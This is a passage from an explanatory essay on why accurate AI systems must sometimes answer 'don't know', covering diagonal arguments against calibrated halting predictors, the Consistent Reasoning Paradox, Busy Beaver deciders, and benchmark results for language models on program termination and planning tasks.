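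The program could run A 10,001 times and loop forever if a majority of the outputs were "halts". But at p = 0.5 the majority is equally likely to go either way, so the program again halts with probability one half. With any fixed number of runs, the program's probability of halting changes smoothly from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal p at some point. A program can defeat every calibrated system only if its probability of halting jumps as p changes.

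Panigrahy and Sharan get the jump from a method called best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler wants to find out which of several machines pays out most often, in as few plays as possible. The first "arm" in their program is a fair coin flip, which counts as a win half the time. To play the second, the program runs A on the program's own text, and the play counts as a win if A outputs "halts". The program compares the arms with a 2013 algorithm by Zohar Karnin and colleagues, which keeps playing until it has enough evidence and picks the better arm with probability at least 0.99. If the algorithm picks the second arm, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A has to be well-behaved, because otherwise a single play might never end.

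If the arms differ by ε, the algorithm needs roughly 1/ε² plays, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly. A difference of 0.01 takes on the order of ten thousand plays and a difference of 0.001 on the order of a million. There is no upper limit, and that is what makes the jump possible. The proof considers each value that p, the probability that A outputs "halts" for this program, could have:

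| p | Program's probability of halting | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | From 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

The algorithm's guarantee covers only arms that differ, so the second row needs a separate argument. Suppose that at p = 0.5 the algorithm finished within some number of steps with probability above 0.1. It would then pick one of the two arms with probability above 0.05. If p changed by a tiny amount that made this arm slightly worse than the other, the results over those steps would have almost the same probabilities. The algorithm would therefore still pick this arm with probability well above 0.01, which contradicts the guarantee. So at p = 0.5 the program most likely keeps comparing the arms forever.

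A violates calibration in each of the first three rows, so a calibrated A must have p = 0. Anyone who assumes that A is calibrated can conclude that the program halts with probability at least 0.99, although A never outputs "halts" for it.

### A gap in the last step

Panigrahy and Sharan also conclude that A outputs "don't know" with probability 1. This does not follow, because the cases rule out only the output "halts". The program fails to halt with probability at most 0.01, and the definition allows a difference of 0.25. A could therefore output "does not halt" in about a quarter of its runs on this program and still be calibrated.

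Choosing a different program would not close the gap for every well-behaved system. Consider a perverse system that tosses a coin until it comes up heads and uses the number of tosses, N, as a time limit. It then runs the given program for N steps. If the program stops, the system outputs "does not halt" one time in five, and in all other cases it outputs "don't know". (If the program makes random choices, the system tries every possible sequence of choices and counts the program as stopping only if at least 80% of them lead to a stop.)

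On any program that halts, this system outputs "does not halt" with a probability above 0 and at most 0.2. The true probability of not halting is close enough for the system to count as calibrated, even though every answer it gives about a deterministic program is false. It also finishes with probability 1, which is all that Panigrahy and Sharan require of a well-behaved randomised program. But no program that halts with probability at least 0.99 makes this system always abstain, so the theorem is false as they state it.

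Their broader conclusion still holds, because a calibrated system never gives the right answer for the program in their proof and so is not a human-level reasoning system. But users can't count on it to answer "don't know" instead, because the definition allows a false answer about a quarter of the time.

The full theorem does hold for systems with a fixed time limit. Such a system can make only finitely many random choices on a given question. A diagonal program can therefore try every combination of them and calculate the exact probability of each output, with no need for sampling. It then acts as follows:

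- If A never outputs "halts" or "does not halt", the program stops.
- If A sometimes outputs "halts", the program stops when the probability of that output is below one half, and otherwise loops forever.
- If A never outputs "halts" but sometimes outputs "does not halt", the program loops forever when the probability of "does not halt" is below one half, and otherwise stops.

If A has any chance of giving an answer, the program's behaviour puts that answer outside the permitted band. A calibrated A must therefore always abstain, and the program then certainly stops.

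### Forecasts that affect their own truth

Self-reference can also prevent calibration in the usual sense. If it rains on exactly the days when the forecaster gives rain a probability below 50%, then rain follows every low forecast and never follows a high one, so the forecaster is badly calibrated. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), David Oakes and Philip Dawid proved that no deterministic forecaster can always be calibrated, and Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised one can. Randomising helps if the weather is settled before the forecaster's random choice is known. The forecaster can then choose at random between, say, 49% and 51%, and the weather can't reliably be the opposite of what the chosen forecast suggests.

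*Logical Induction* gives a computable method that handles such questions without abstaining. It resembles a betting market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

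Given a sequence of programs that all halt and are quick to write down, the method learns to assign each a probability of halting near 1, often long before anyone could finish running it. If the programs never halt but the underlying axioms cannot prove this, the method never becomes certain that they run forever, but it learns to assign a probability near 0 to their halting within any computable time limit, however fast that limit grows from one program to the next.

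*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same method, considers the objection that the crux of the halting problem is self-reference, not prediction. *Logical Induction* discusses a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying shares below 50 cents and by selling them at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The method allows only strategies that change continuously with the price, as if traders could read prices only to a limited precision. A trader who shifts from buying to selling must then do neither at some price in between, so a stable price exists. The majority-vote program failed against calibrated systems for the same reason, since a fixed number of runs also measures p only to a limited precision.

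A related idea is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that make random choices and may consult the oracle themselves. As *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains, the oracle correctly reports whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given threshold, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability then equals the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can give consistent answers for all such programs at once.

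*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that reflective oracles cannot decide halting, because their random answers remove the information needed to do so. It also notes that no program can compute a reflective oracle. An AI system is a program, and if it has a time limit, a diagonal program can copy its code and calculate exactly how often the system will give each answer.

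## What a "don't know" answer means, and how often it is needed

The diagonal programs show that an accurate system must sometimes output "don't know", but not what a user can conclude from that output or how often to expect it.

### Three reasons for abstaining

A system may abstain because its time ran out, because its method does not cover the instance, or because any answer it gave would make itself false. The million-step checker gives the same output in all three situations:

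| Program | What the program does | Why the checker outputs "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Counts down from two million | Stops | Its time runs out |
| Counts up from zero without end | Runs forever | It looks only for stops and repetitions, and here there are none |
| The checker's diagonal program | Runs forever | Either answer would be false |
| The mirror version of that program | Stops | Either answer would be false |

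The checker reaches its limit and gives up on all four programs, so we can't tell from its output or log which reason applies. If we turn the four programs into planning problems, the first and last have a plan and the other two don't. So a planner's "don't know" is not by itself evidence that no plan exists.

Users who know how the planner works, or know its past record, can sometimes infer more from a "don't know". If a breadth-first planner stops after trying every sequence of up to 20 moves, there is no plan of that length or shorter, though there may be a longer one. Or suppose half of a company's delivery problems have a plan, and its planner finds one for 95% of those and abstains on everything else. Then about 95% of its abstentions are on problems with no plan. This second inference fails for problems unlike those in the record.

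A system can state some reasons for abstaining, such as running out of time. But no program can always tell whether the system missed a correct answer or whether any answer it gave would have made itself false. Take any program M, and write a program Q that first runs M and, if M stops, runs the system on Q itself and does the opposite of what the system predicts. Suppose the system abstains on Q. If M stops, any answer about Q would have been false. If M runs forever, so does Q, and the system missed the correct answer, "does not halt". A program that could always tell these two cases apart could therefore solve the halting problem.

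"Don't know" also describes the system more than the problem. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls the instances on which an accurate solver abstains its hard instances. Any one of them can be fixed by storing its correct answer in the solver, so no instance is hard for every accurate solver. But the repaired solver still has a hard instance, which was also hard for the original, so every accurate solver has infinitely many. The repair also requires knowing which answer to store, and nobody knows, for example, whether a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture will halt.

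The diagonal instance is the exception to this uncertainty. Someone who recognises it and trusts the system can work out that the program runs forever or, in the mirror version, that it stops. The system answers "don't know" in both cases, so the conclusion comes from reading the program's code rather than from the answer itself.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Abstention can also be necessary on problems that look much more ordinary. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Jen will have two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 of a unit per second. She needs one unit in total in as little time as possible. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If both rates were 1/2, any division of the two seconds between the treatments would be equally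 good.

The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rates. A sentence can give a rate as a fraction, or as a program that prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate for any n. One program for 1/2 always prints 0.5, and another prints 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Two sentences are equivalent if they describe the same problem. An AI reasons consistently, in the paper's sense, if whenever it is correct on one sentence, it is also correct on every equivalent one, much as a person who can answer "What is the time?" can also answer "Tell me the time!"

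The Consistent Reasoning Paradox (CRP) has five parts, all about the same collection of problems. The collection contains exactly one tie, meaning a problem with more than one right answer. An answer counts as right if it is within 0.1 of a true solution.

CRP I states that if we choose one sentence for each problem, some AI answers all the chosen sentences correctly. On any other sentence, it may run forever but never gives a wrong answer. Such an AI can compute both rates more and more precisely until it can tell which is larger. This works for every problem except the tie, where the comparison never ends, so the AI can store the chosen sentence for the tie together with a right answer.

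According to CRP II, an AI that answers every sentence will be wrong on infinitely many of them, however much time and memory it has. In simplified form, the proof applies the diagonal program to the dosage question by putting the AI's own code into the programs that describe the rates. These programs run the AI on the question they belong to and print 1/2 while it is working. If the AI gives most of the time to the first treatment, they make the second slightly faster, and otherwise they make the first slightly faster, so the AI's answer is wrong. The later the answer comes, the smaller they make the difference, so that the values already printed stay within the permitted error.

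Anyone with the AI's code can write these failure sentences down. For any number N, there are N of them, each no longer than the AI's code plus about 3,300 characters plus log N. The 3,300 figure is for the programming language MATLAB, and other common languages have similar figures. For a trillion failure sentences, each would be at most about 3,312 characters longer than the AI's code. Each sentence has to include only the part of the code that handles such arithmetic, so it may be much shorter than the whole AI.

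CRP III concerns a second AI that checks the first one's answers. Any checker that always gives a verdict will be wrong infinitely often, even if it is given a correct solution to each problem, because a problem may have several solutions. Suppose the checker is told that using only the first treatment is correct, and the AI has answered that Jen should use only the second. The AI is right if the rates are equal and wrong if they differ even slightly, so the checker has to determine whether they are exactly equal.

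Random choices do not let a checker be right on more sentences. If a randomised checker is right with probability above one half on every sentence in some set, a deterministic checker can be right on all of them. The deterministic checker runs the randomised one on every sequence of coin tosses, in order of increasing length, until one verdict accounts for more than half of the probability, and then gives that verdict, which must be right.

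The theorem proved by Bastounis and colleagues rules out a checker that beats a coin toss on every sentence. It allows a checker that is right about 99.9% of the questions people actually ask and hopeless on the rest. Their conclusion that an AI cannot be "almost sure", and that it either knows for certain or might as well toss a coin, therefore goes too far if "almost sure" has its everyday meaning.

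CRP IV states that an AI may give a correct answer that no AI can explain, where an explanation means a proof in ZFC. One can construct such a question by having the rate programs search for a ZFC proof that some particular answer is right, and make the other treatment slightly faster if they find one. The answer would then be wrong, and this would also be provable in ZFC, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then, no such proof exists, the rates stay equal and every division of the time is right. As with the proof-searching systems discussed earlier, "no AI can explain it" means only that no AI can prove an answer right from the axioms of ZFC alone.

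According to CRP V, the positive part, there is an AI that accepts every sentence in the collection, together with a number of minutes, M. Within M minutes it outputs either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". For each problem except the tie, it answers if M is large enough. On the tie it outputs "I don't know" however large M is, because it never confirms that the rates are equal, even though any division of the two seconds would be right.

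### Why the system has to give up

Bastounis and colleagues call an accurate system that can abstain "trustworthy". They define its "I don't know" function as 1 for every question the system eventually answers and 0 for every question it never answers. For the AI in CRP V, the function is 0 for every sentence that describes the tie and 1 for all the others.

They classify such functions by how a program can compute them. A function is in the class Δ₁ if some program takes a sentence and outputs the correct 0 or 1. It is in the larger class Σ₁ if some program takes a sentence and a number n and outputs a 0 or 1 that can only change from 0 to 1 as n grows, and that eventually reaches the correct value. An output of 1 is therefore final, but an output of 0 may still change to 1. For functions with the values 0 and 1, Δ₁ corresponds to decidable problems and Σ₁ to semi-decidable ones.

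The function for the treatment problems is in Σ₁. Suppose the rates are 0.5 and 0.500001. An AI that gets increasingly accurate approximations from the two programs will be certain that the rates differ by n = 22 at the latest, because the possible errors are then too small to explain the difference. The output is 1 from that point on. If the rates are equal, the output stays at 0.

But the function is not in Δ₁. A program that computed it would determine, for every pair of rate programs, whether the rates were equal. It could then give any division of the time when the rates were equal and compare the rates when they were not, and so answer every sentence in the collection correctly, which CRP II rules out.

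This is why the AI needs M. Without M, an AI that answered every problem with a single solution and output "I don't know" on the tie would compute the function. With M, the AI can stop at any time without having determined whether more time would have helped. No fixed M is large enough for every question, because the difference between the rates can be arbitrarily small. When the AI outputs "I don't know" after an hour, no mechanical method can determine in general whether two hours would have been enough.

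Bastounis and colleagues also prove a converse. An accurate AI with a give-up parameter can achieve a proposed division of the questions into answered and unanswered ones exactly when the corresponding function is in Σ₁ and some algorithm gives right answers wherever the function is 1. They describe the "I don't know" function as something that modern AI lacks. The function is a description of where an accurate system abstains, not a separate component, so even the million-step checker has one. A chatbot that lacks one is simply a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong answers.

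### How the paradox differs from the halting problem

The paradox concerns problems that are strictly easier than the halting problem, meaning that a device that solved the halting problem could solve them, but not vice versa. They are easier partly because a solver doesn't have to recognise the tie, where any sensible answer will do. An AI can also answer each problem correctly when the wording is fixed in advance, so the difficulty arises only when it has to accept every equivalent wording.

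Bastounis and colleagues prove that matching each sentence to its problem is strictly harder than answering it, so the difficulty is not simply that of recognising equivalent sentences either. They give the example of a question in which the number of polar bears in the Sahara equals zero times a, where a long program describes a. We can see that the answer is zero without working out a.

However, the "equivalent sentences" in the proof contain programs, unlike everyday paraphrases. To see that two of them describe the same rate, one may have to predict what a very long program will do, which people can't do reliably either. The theorem therefore shows less about ordinary consistency than the example of asking for the time suggests.

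*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) warns against applying the theorem directly to language models, because current models may not reason consistently in the required sense. The warning is sound, but the length of the failure sentences seems a better reason for it. CRP II covers every AI that answers every sentence, whether or not it reasons consistently, but the AI must accept sentences of any length. A language model accepts only a limited amount of text, and a failure sentence that included the model's own parameters would be far longer than that limit.

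Bastounis and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that a human-level AI could not limit the length of its input, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a string of any length. This is the least convincing step in their argument, since finding the last digit of a long string is much easier than working through a program of the same length.

Ravikumar also separates four things that people call abstention in language models: the theorem's "I don't know", declining because the model's confidence is too low, refusing because a policy forbids the answer, and giving only a partial answer. A confidence threshold is not an "I don't know" function in the theorem's sense, because a model can be confident and wrong. A chatbot's refusal therefore has more possible explanations than the three that apply to an accurate solver.

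### How many programs a solver can settle

Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that a general-purpose system might come across questions that involve calls to itself. To test whether programs that make such calls are rare, and whether only they force an accurate solver to abstain, researchers have asked what share of all programs of a given size a solver can settle. Only large sizes matter, because a solver could store the correct answers for every program up to some fixed size.

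The most encouraging result is by Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They count Turing machines whose tape has a left end. Each machine has n states, and a rule for each state and symbol gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. If the rules are chosen at random, then as long as the machine keeps entering new states, its head is equally likely to move left or right. George Pólya proved that a random walk like this, starting at the end of the tape, will eventually fall off it with probability 1. If n is large, this will most likely happen before the machine repeats a state.

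A solver can therefore simulate each machine for n steps and decide whether it halts for a share of machines that approaches 100% as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if it is undecidable only on a vanishing share of cases. But the solver succeeds here only because nearly all the machines fall off the tape almost immediately. Nearly all of them halt if falling off the tape counts as halting, and hardly any do otherwise.

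The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head can't fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that a solver can still settle about 13.5% of large machines, the ones with no rule that leads to the halting state. Whether a solver could settle nearly all large machines was still an open problem according to *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) and *Generic case completeness* (2016).

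Rybalov proved in 2007 that, on either kind of tape, the share of machines a solver misses cannot shrink exponentially fast as the number of states grows. Every machine has many larger copies that behave the same way but have extra states they never enter. If a solver misses the original for a reason that also applies to the copies, it misses all of them.

### Why the share depends on the encoding

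How often an accurate solver must answer "don't know" can depend on how programs are written down. Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that, with a suitable numbering of all programs, the share that the solver must leave unanswered can approach 100%. With another numbering it can approach zero, and with a third it keeps rising and falling without settling.

Valmari illustrates this with an invented language called SpaciousC++. A program in this language runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise stops immediately. Any C++ program can be rewritten in SpaciousC++ by adding spaces, so the language is just as powerful. But almost all of its programs stop immediately, and a solver can identify them by counting spaces. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". Something similar happens in real languages if we count every string of characters as a program, because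 nearly all long strings contain errors that prevent them from running.

To exclude such tricks, Lynch considered languages that don't waste space. Bienvenu and colleagues call a language effectively optimal if a mechanical procedure can translate programs from any other language into it, adding at most a fixed number of bits. For each such language, there is a share above zero such that every accurate solver must fail to answer for at least that share of programs at all sufficiently large sizes.

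Their proof uses programs that don't refer to themselves. For example, suppose the results of 1,000 coin tosses are written as a string of 0s and 1s. A program searches for another program, shorter than 500 bits, that prints this string, and stops if it finds one. Fewer than one in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of this length can be printed by such a short program, so the search will almost certainly go on forever.

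Yet an accurate solver can confirm this for only finitely many strings, of whatever length. Suppose it could confirm it for infinitely many. A short program could then run the solver until it confirmed a very long string, and print that string. The short program would be a short description of a string that supposedly had none. (The strings with short descriptions form a simple set in Post's sense.)

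In an effectively optimal language, each of these search programs is at most c bits longer than its string, where c is fixed. They therefore make up at least about one in 2ᶜ of all programs, and an accurate solver misses nearly all of them. This guaranteed share may be tiny, such as about one in a million if c is 20.

The example also shows how much requiring accuracy can limit what a system answers. Anyone could bet on "does not halt" for a random string and expect never to lose, but a system that must be right with certainty has to abstain.

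Weakening the requirement on the language even slightly changes the result. Bienvenu and colleagues describe languages that are as compact as any other, but in which the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. If a solver has stored that between 36% and 37% of programs of a certain length halt, it can output "halts" for the first 36%, "does not halt" for the last 63%, and "don't know" for the 1% in between. In these languages, accurate solvers can reduce the share they miss below any chosen level at infinitely many lengths, but not at every length.

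The share of abstentions also depends on which halting question is asked. Valmari considers languages in which any text may follow the end of a program and the computer ignores it. Most long programs are then short programs followed by ignored text. If the question is whether a program halts with no input, a solver with a large enough table of short programs can keep its share of abstentions below any chosen level. This method fails when the question is whether a program halts on its own text, because the extra text is then part of the input, and two programs that differ only in that text may behave differently. For every accurate solver, the share of abstentions then exceeds some fixed level at infinitely many program sizes.

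For C++ itself, Valmari counts pairs of a program and an input, leaving out programs with comments because they would dominate the count. He proves that every accurate solver abstains on at least some fixed share of all sufficiently large pairs. This holds separately for pairs that halt and for pairs that don't. The proof assumes unlimited memory.

Allowing wrong answers would not remove the problem entirely. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) studied solvers that always answer but may be wrong, in languages where every program has enough longer equivalents. They found that there is a fixed error rate above zero that every such solver exceeds at infinitely many program sizes. But for any chosen error rate above zero, some solver stays below it at infinitely many other sizes. That solver stores the approximate share of programs that halt, runs all programs of a given size in parallel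 until that share has stopped, and answers "does not halt" for the rest. An accurate version can answer "don't know" for the rest instead. It then misses few of the programs that halt, but it confirms none that run forever.

All these results give every program of a given size equal weight. But programmers don't choose programs at random, and they usually intend a program to stop for a reason they could explain. We therefore have to measure how often a solver outputs "don't know" on the code that people write.

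## What termination provers, planners and language models do

Programmers can run a termination prover to check whether their code will stop. The prover searches for the kind of reason a programmer might give. If a loop subtracts 1 from x for as long as x is positive, it stops because x falls on every pass and can't stay positive forever. Researchers call such a falling quantity a ranking function. If a loop adds 2 to x for as long as x is even, and x starts even, it runs forever because an even number plus 2 is even. The even numbers form a recurrent set, meaning that from every state in the set the program can move to another state in the set. If the prover finds neither kind of reason before its time runs out, it outputs "unknown".

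Some tools relax this standard. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes the two leading tools in a 2025 competition. UAutomizer represents the paths through a program as an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, and eliminates paths that a logic solver shows to be impossible. PROTON first searches for a state that the program can return to repeatedly, which would prove that the program can run forever. If it finds none, it falls back on checks that give high confidence in termination. PROTON won the competition, but these checks are not enough to make it accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

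### Settling every five-state machine

The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers, requires proof of its results. It works on a problem that Tibor Radó posed in 1962, which is to find BB(n), the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knows BB(n) can determine whether any such machine halts on a blank tape, because a machine that is still running after BB(n) steps will never stop. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, since it would solve the halting problem, but people may still find the value for a particular n.

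*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine in 1989 that stops after this many steps. The hard part was to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never stops. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables of rules, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never uses. Leaving out these duplicates reduces the number to 181,385,789.

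The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, which take a machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. If one decider outputs UNKNOWN, the next one runs on the same machine. Almost all of them look for an invariant, which is a set of configurations that the machine never leaves and in which it never stops. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe.

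The deciders left 13 machines undecided, and contributors wrote a separate proof for each. One, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

All of this is written in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. The Coq file proves that the deciders are correct, then runs them on every machine, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Readers who trust Coq don't need to trust the contributors, some of whom are anonymous. They only have to check that a 121-line file states the theorem and its definitions correctly. In July 2026 contributors also completed a version in Lean, another proof assistant. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on the field, credits Marcelo Fornet with using Claude to translate the proof for all but two of the machines.

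For five-state machines on a blank tape, there is a system that is accurate, complete and trusted by anyone who accepts Coq. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results, since a solver can store the right answers to any finite collection of questions. The system still has a diagonal program, but it can't be a five-state machine, because the system classifies all of those correctly.

### The machines left over at six states

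With six states, the same method of removing duplicates leaves about 33 billion machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 of them, which the collaboration calls holdouts, were undecided on 30 October 2026, or about one in 25 million. Some holdouts are equivalent, meaning that settling one settles another, and counting equivalent machines only once leaves 608. BusyBeaverWiki's list for the end of December 2025 had 1,326 holdouts, though part of the fall since then came from grouping equivalent machines.

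Simulation is of limited use here. One six-state machine is known to stop, but only after more than 2^2^2^… steps, where the number of twos is itself an exponent tower of 65,536 twos. Contributors showed this by proving rules that skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

Other machines lead to unsolved problems in number theory. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect computes a sequence of numbers starting from 8. Each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down to a whole number, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

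If odd and even numbers occur like the results of fair coin flips, this will almost certainly never happen. Blanchard and colleagues estimate its probability as a number with more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point. But nobody has a proof, and the problem resembles the unsolved Collatz problem. Without a proof, an accurate system has to output "don't know", even though "does not halt" is very likely correct.

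Nothing in Antihydra's rules refers to the deciders, so the diagonal argument doesn't explain why they fail on it. They lack a suitable method, and somebody may find one. AI systems have recently done much of the work on such machines. The collaboration's list fell from 964 holdouts to 797 during September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's progress. In the related problem for machines with two states and five symbols, contributors used GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics, to produce 22 proofs in Lean. BusyBeaverWiki records that a check in Coq confirmed the proofs in November, leaving 37 holdouts.

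An AI system can also make progress on a machine without settling whether it stops. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system, built on the language model Gemini, that watches a simulated machine and looks for patterns on its tape. The system then conjectures rules that summarise many steps at a time and tries to prove in Lean that they are exact. For each of eleven six-state holdouts with no previously published analysis, it proved that the machine stops exactly when a Collatz-like sequence meets a particular condition. Nobody yet knows whether these sequences ever meet their conditions, so the correct output for all eleven machines is still "don't know". But mathematicians now have a precise arithmetic question to work on for each machine.

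The obstacles get worse as the number of states grows. One 25-state machine stops only if some even number greater than two is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. So an accurate system that answers only when it finds a ZF proof can't settle every 748-state machine, even with unlimited time. The true threshold is probably much lower. Blanchard and colleagues cite Aaronson's conjecture that ZF can't determine even BB(20).

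### Language models on the termination of C programs

Most of the programs that people write are longer than these machines but much less strange. SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, includes a category on termination. Each task consists of a program in the language C, and the tool must determine whether the program stops on every input. Sultan and colleagues tested language models on the 2,328 programs from 2025, about two-thirds of which always stop. They used the competition's scoring:

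| Output | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct and with valid evidence | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct but without valid evidence | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

A wrong "terminates" loses the most points because it could lead a company to release software that freezes. Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer has more than a 16 in 17 (about 94%) chance of being right. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if the evidence is sure to be valid. The competition therefore encourages tools to abstain when in doubt, but it doesn't require accuracy, and a tool that is right 99% of the time on every program should never abstain.

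The models received a standard prompt with two worked examples and no special training for the task. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 outputs from each model for every program and scored them in two ways. In the first, they drew one output at random. In the second, they drew ten and counted the answer unless some outputs were "terminates" and others "does not terminate", in which case they recorded "unknown".

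| Model | Score with one output | Score with ten | "Unknown" with one | "Unknown" with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

In the competition, PROTON had scored 3,685 and UAutomizer 3,334 out of a possible 4,079. With ten outputs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, but with one output each, both would have finished behind UAutomizer. GPT-4o, the only model in the group without training in extended reasoning, scored far below zero with one output, while a system that always outputs "unknown" would score zero.

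The ranking near the top is only weak evidence of which system is better, because the competition divides the programs into four groups and weights them equally, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest about 1,820. With this weighting, a system loses about 550 points for one wrong "terminates" in the smallest group and about 10 in the largest. GPT-5 and PROTON are 165 points apart, which is less than the penalty for one such mistake in the smallest group and about what a model would lose by answering "unknown" for 260 terminating programs in the largest.

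### Why ten outputs give better scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Ten outputs will all be right about 60% of the time, and all wrong about once in ten trillion attempts. In the other 40% of cases they disagree, and the vote produces an "unknown". The method turns almost every error into an abstention, but it also discards many correct answers.

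This trade raises scores when the scoring deducts 16 or 32 points for an error and none for an abstention. Qwen3-32B abstained on almost a quarter of the programs and gained 2,670 points. But Sultan and colleagues also used a measure that counts "unknown" as a mistake, and by that measure most of the models did worse with ten outputs than with one.

In practice, a model's errors are correlated. A model that gets a program wrong once may make the same mistake ten times, and the unanimous answer will then be wrong. GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several threads at once, mostly by answering "does not terminate" for programs that do. It almost never failed on simple loops and recursion. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore makes a model more cautious but doesn't make it accurate, and users can't tell from the vote alone which answers are systematic mistakes.

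### Right answers without valid evidence

A model that outputs "does not terminate" also has to supply a witness, a graph of program states and steps that contains an endless cycle. Sultan and colleagues checked these witnesses with UAutomizer. When GPT-5 correctly output "does not terminate", its witness was valid 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less for the other models. GPT-5's witnesses all had the right format, so the errors were in the content.

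With evidence this unreliable, a model would maximise its score by answering "does not terminate" only when it was at least about 97.5% confident. It would therefore abstain on some programs that it had probably judged correctly.

The 41% figure may understate what GPT-5 can do, because Sultan and colleagues used only one checking program, whereas the official competition uses several and accepts a witness if any of them does. Program length also matters. On 40 short programs that don't always stop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct witness on its first attempt 80% of the time. When the researchers asked instead for a formula describing exactly which inputs make the program run forever, it succeeded 87% of the time. For the loop that adds 2 to an even number, the formula would be "x starts even". On 40 other programs whose conditions involve products and squares, its success rate fell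 to 77%.

The models didn't have to supply any evidence when they answered "terminates". Anyone who relies on such an answer has to trust the model, but users know that it is sometimes wrong, so they can't trust it in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models have since produced non-termination proofs that a computer can check. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved that 140 programs in Fractran, a minimalist programming language, run forever. BusyBeaverWiki lists them as the last undecided programs of their size. These proofs and the GPT-6 proofs for two-state machines suggest that the gap between giving right answers and giving valid evidence for them has narrowed, although these programs are very different from ordinary C code.

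The models' errors on SV-COMP don't illustrate the impossibility theorem, because the competition's programs don't contain the models and each program has a known correct answer.

### Finding plans

Language models have improved very quickly at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) compared them with classical planners, programs that search systematically for plans. The comparison used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, such as moving blocks, delivering goods and pushing boxes through a warehouse. Some of the block-stacking tasks have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 moves. The language models worked without tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan, and only valid plans counted.

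A second version of the tasks used random strings in place of all the meaningful names. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use information about trucks or blocks from its training.

| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
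| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
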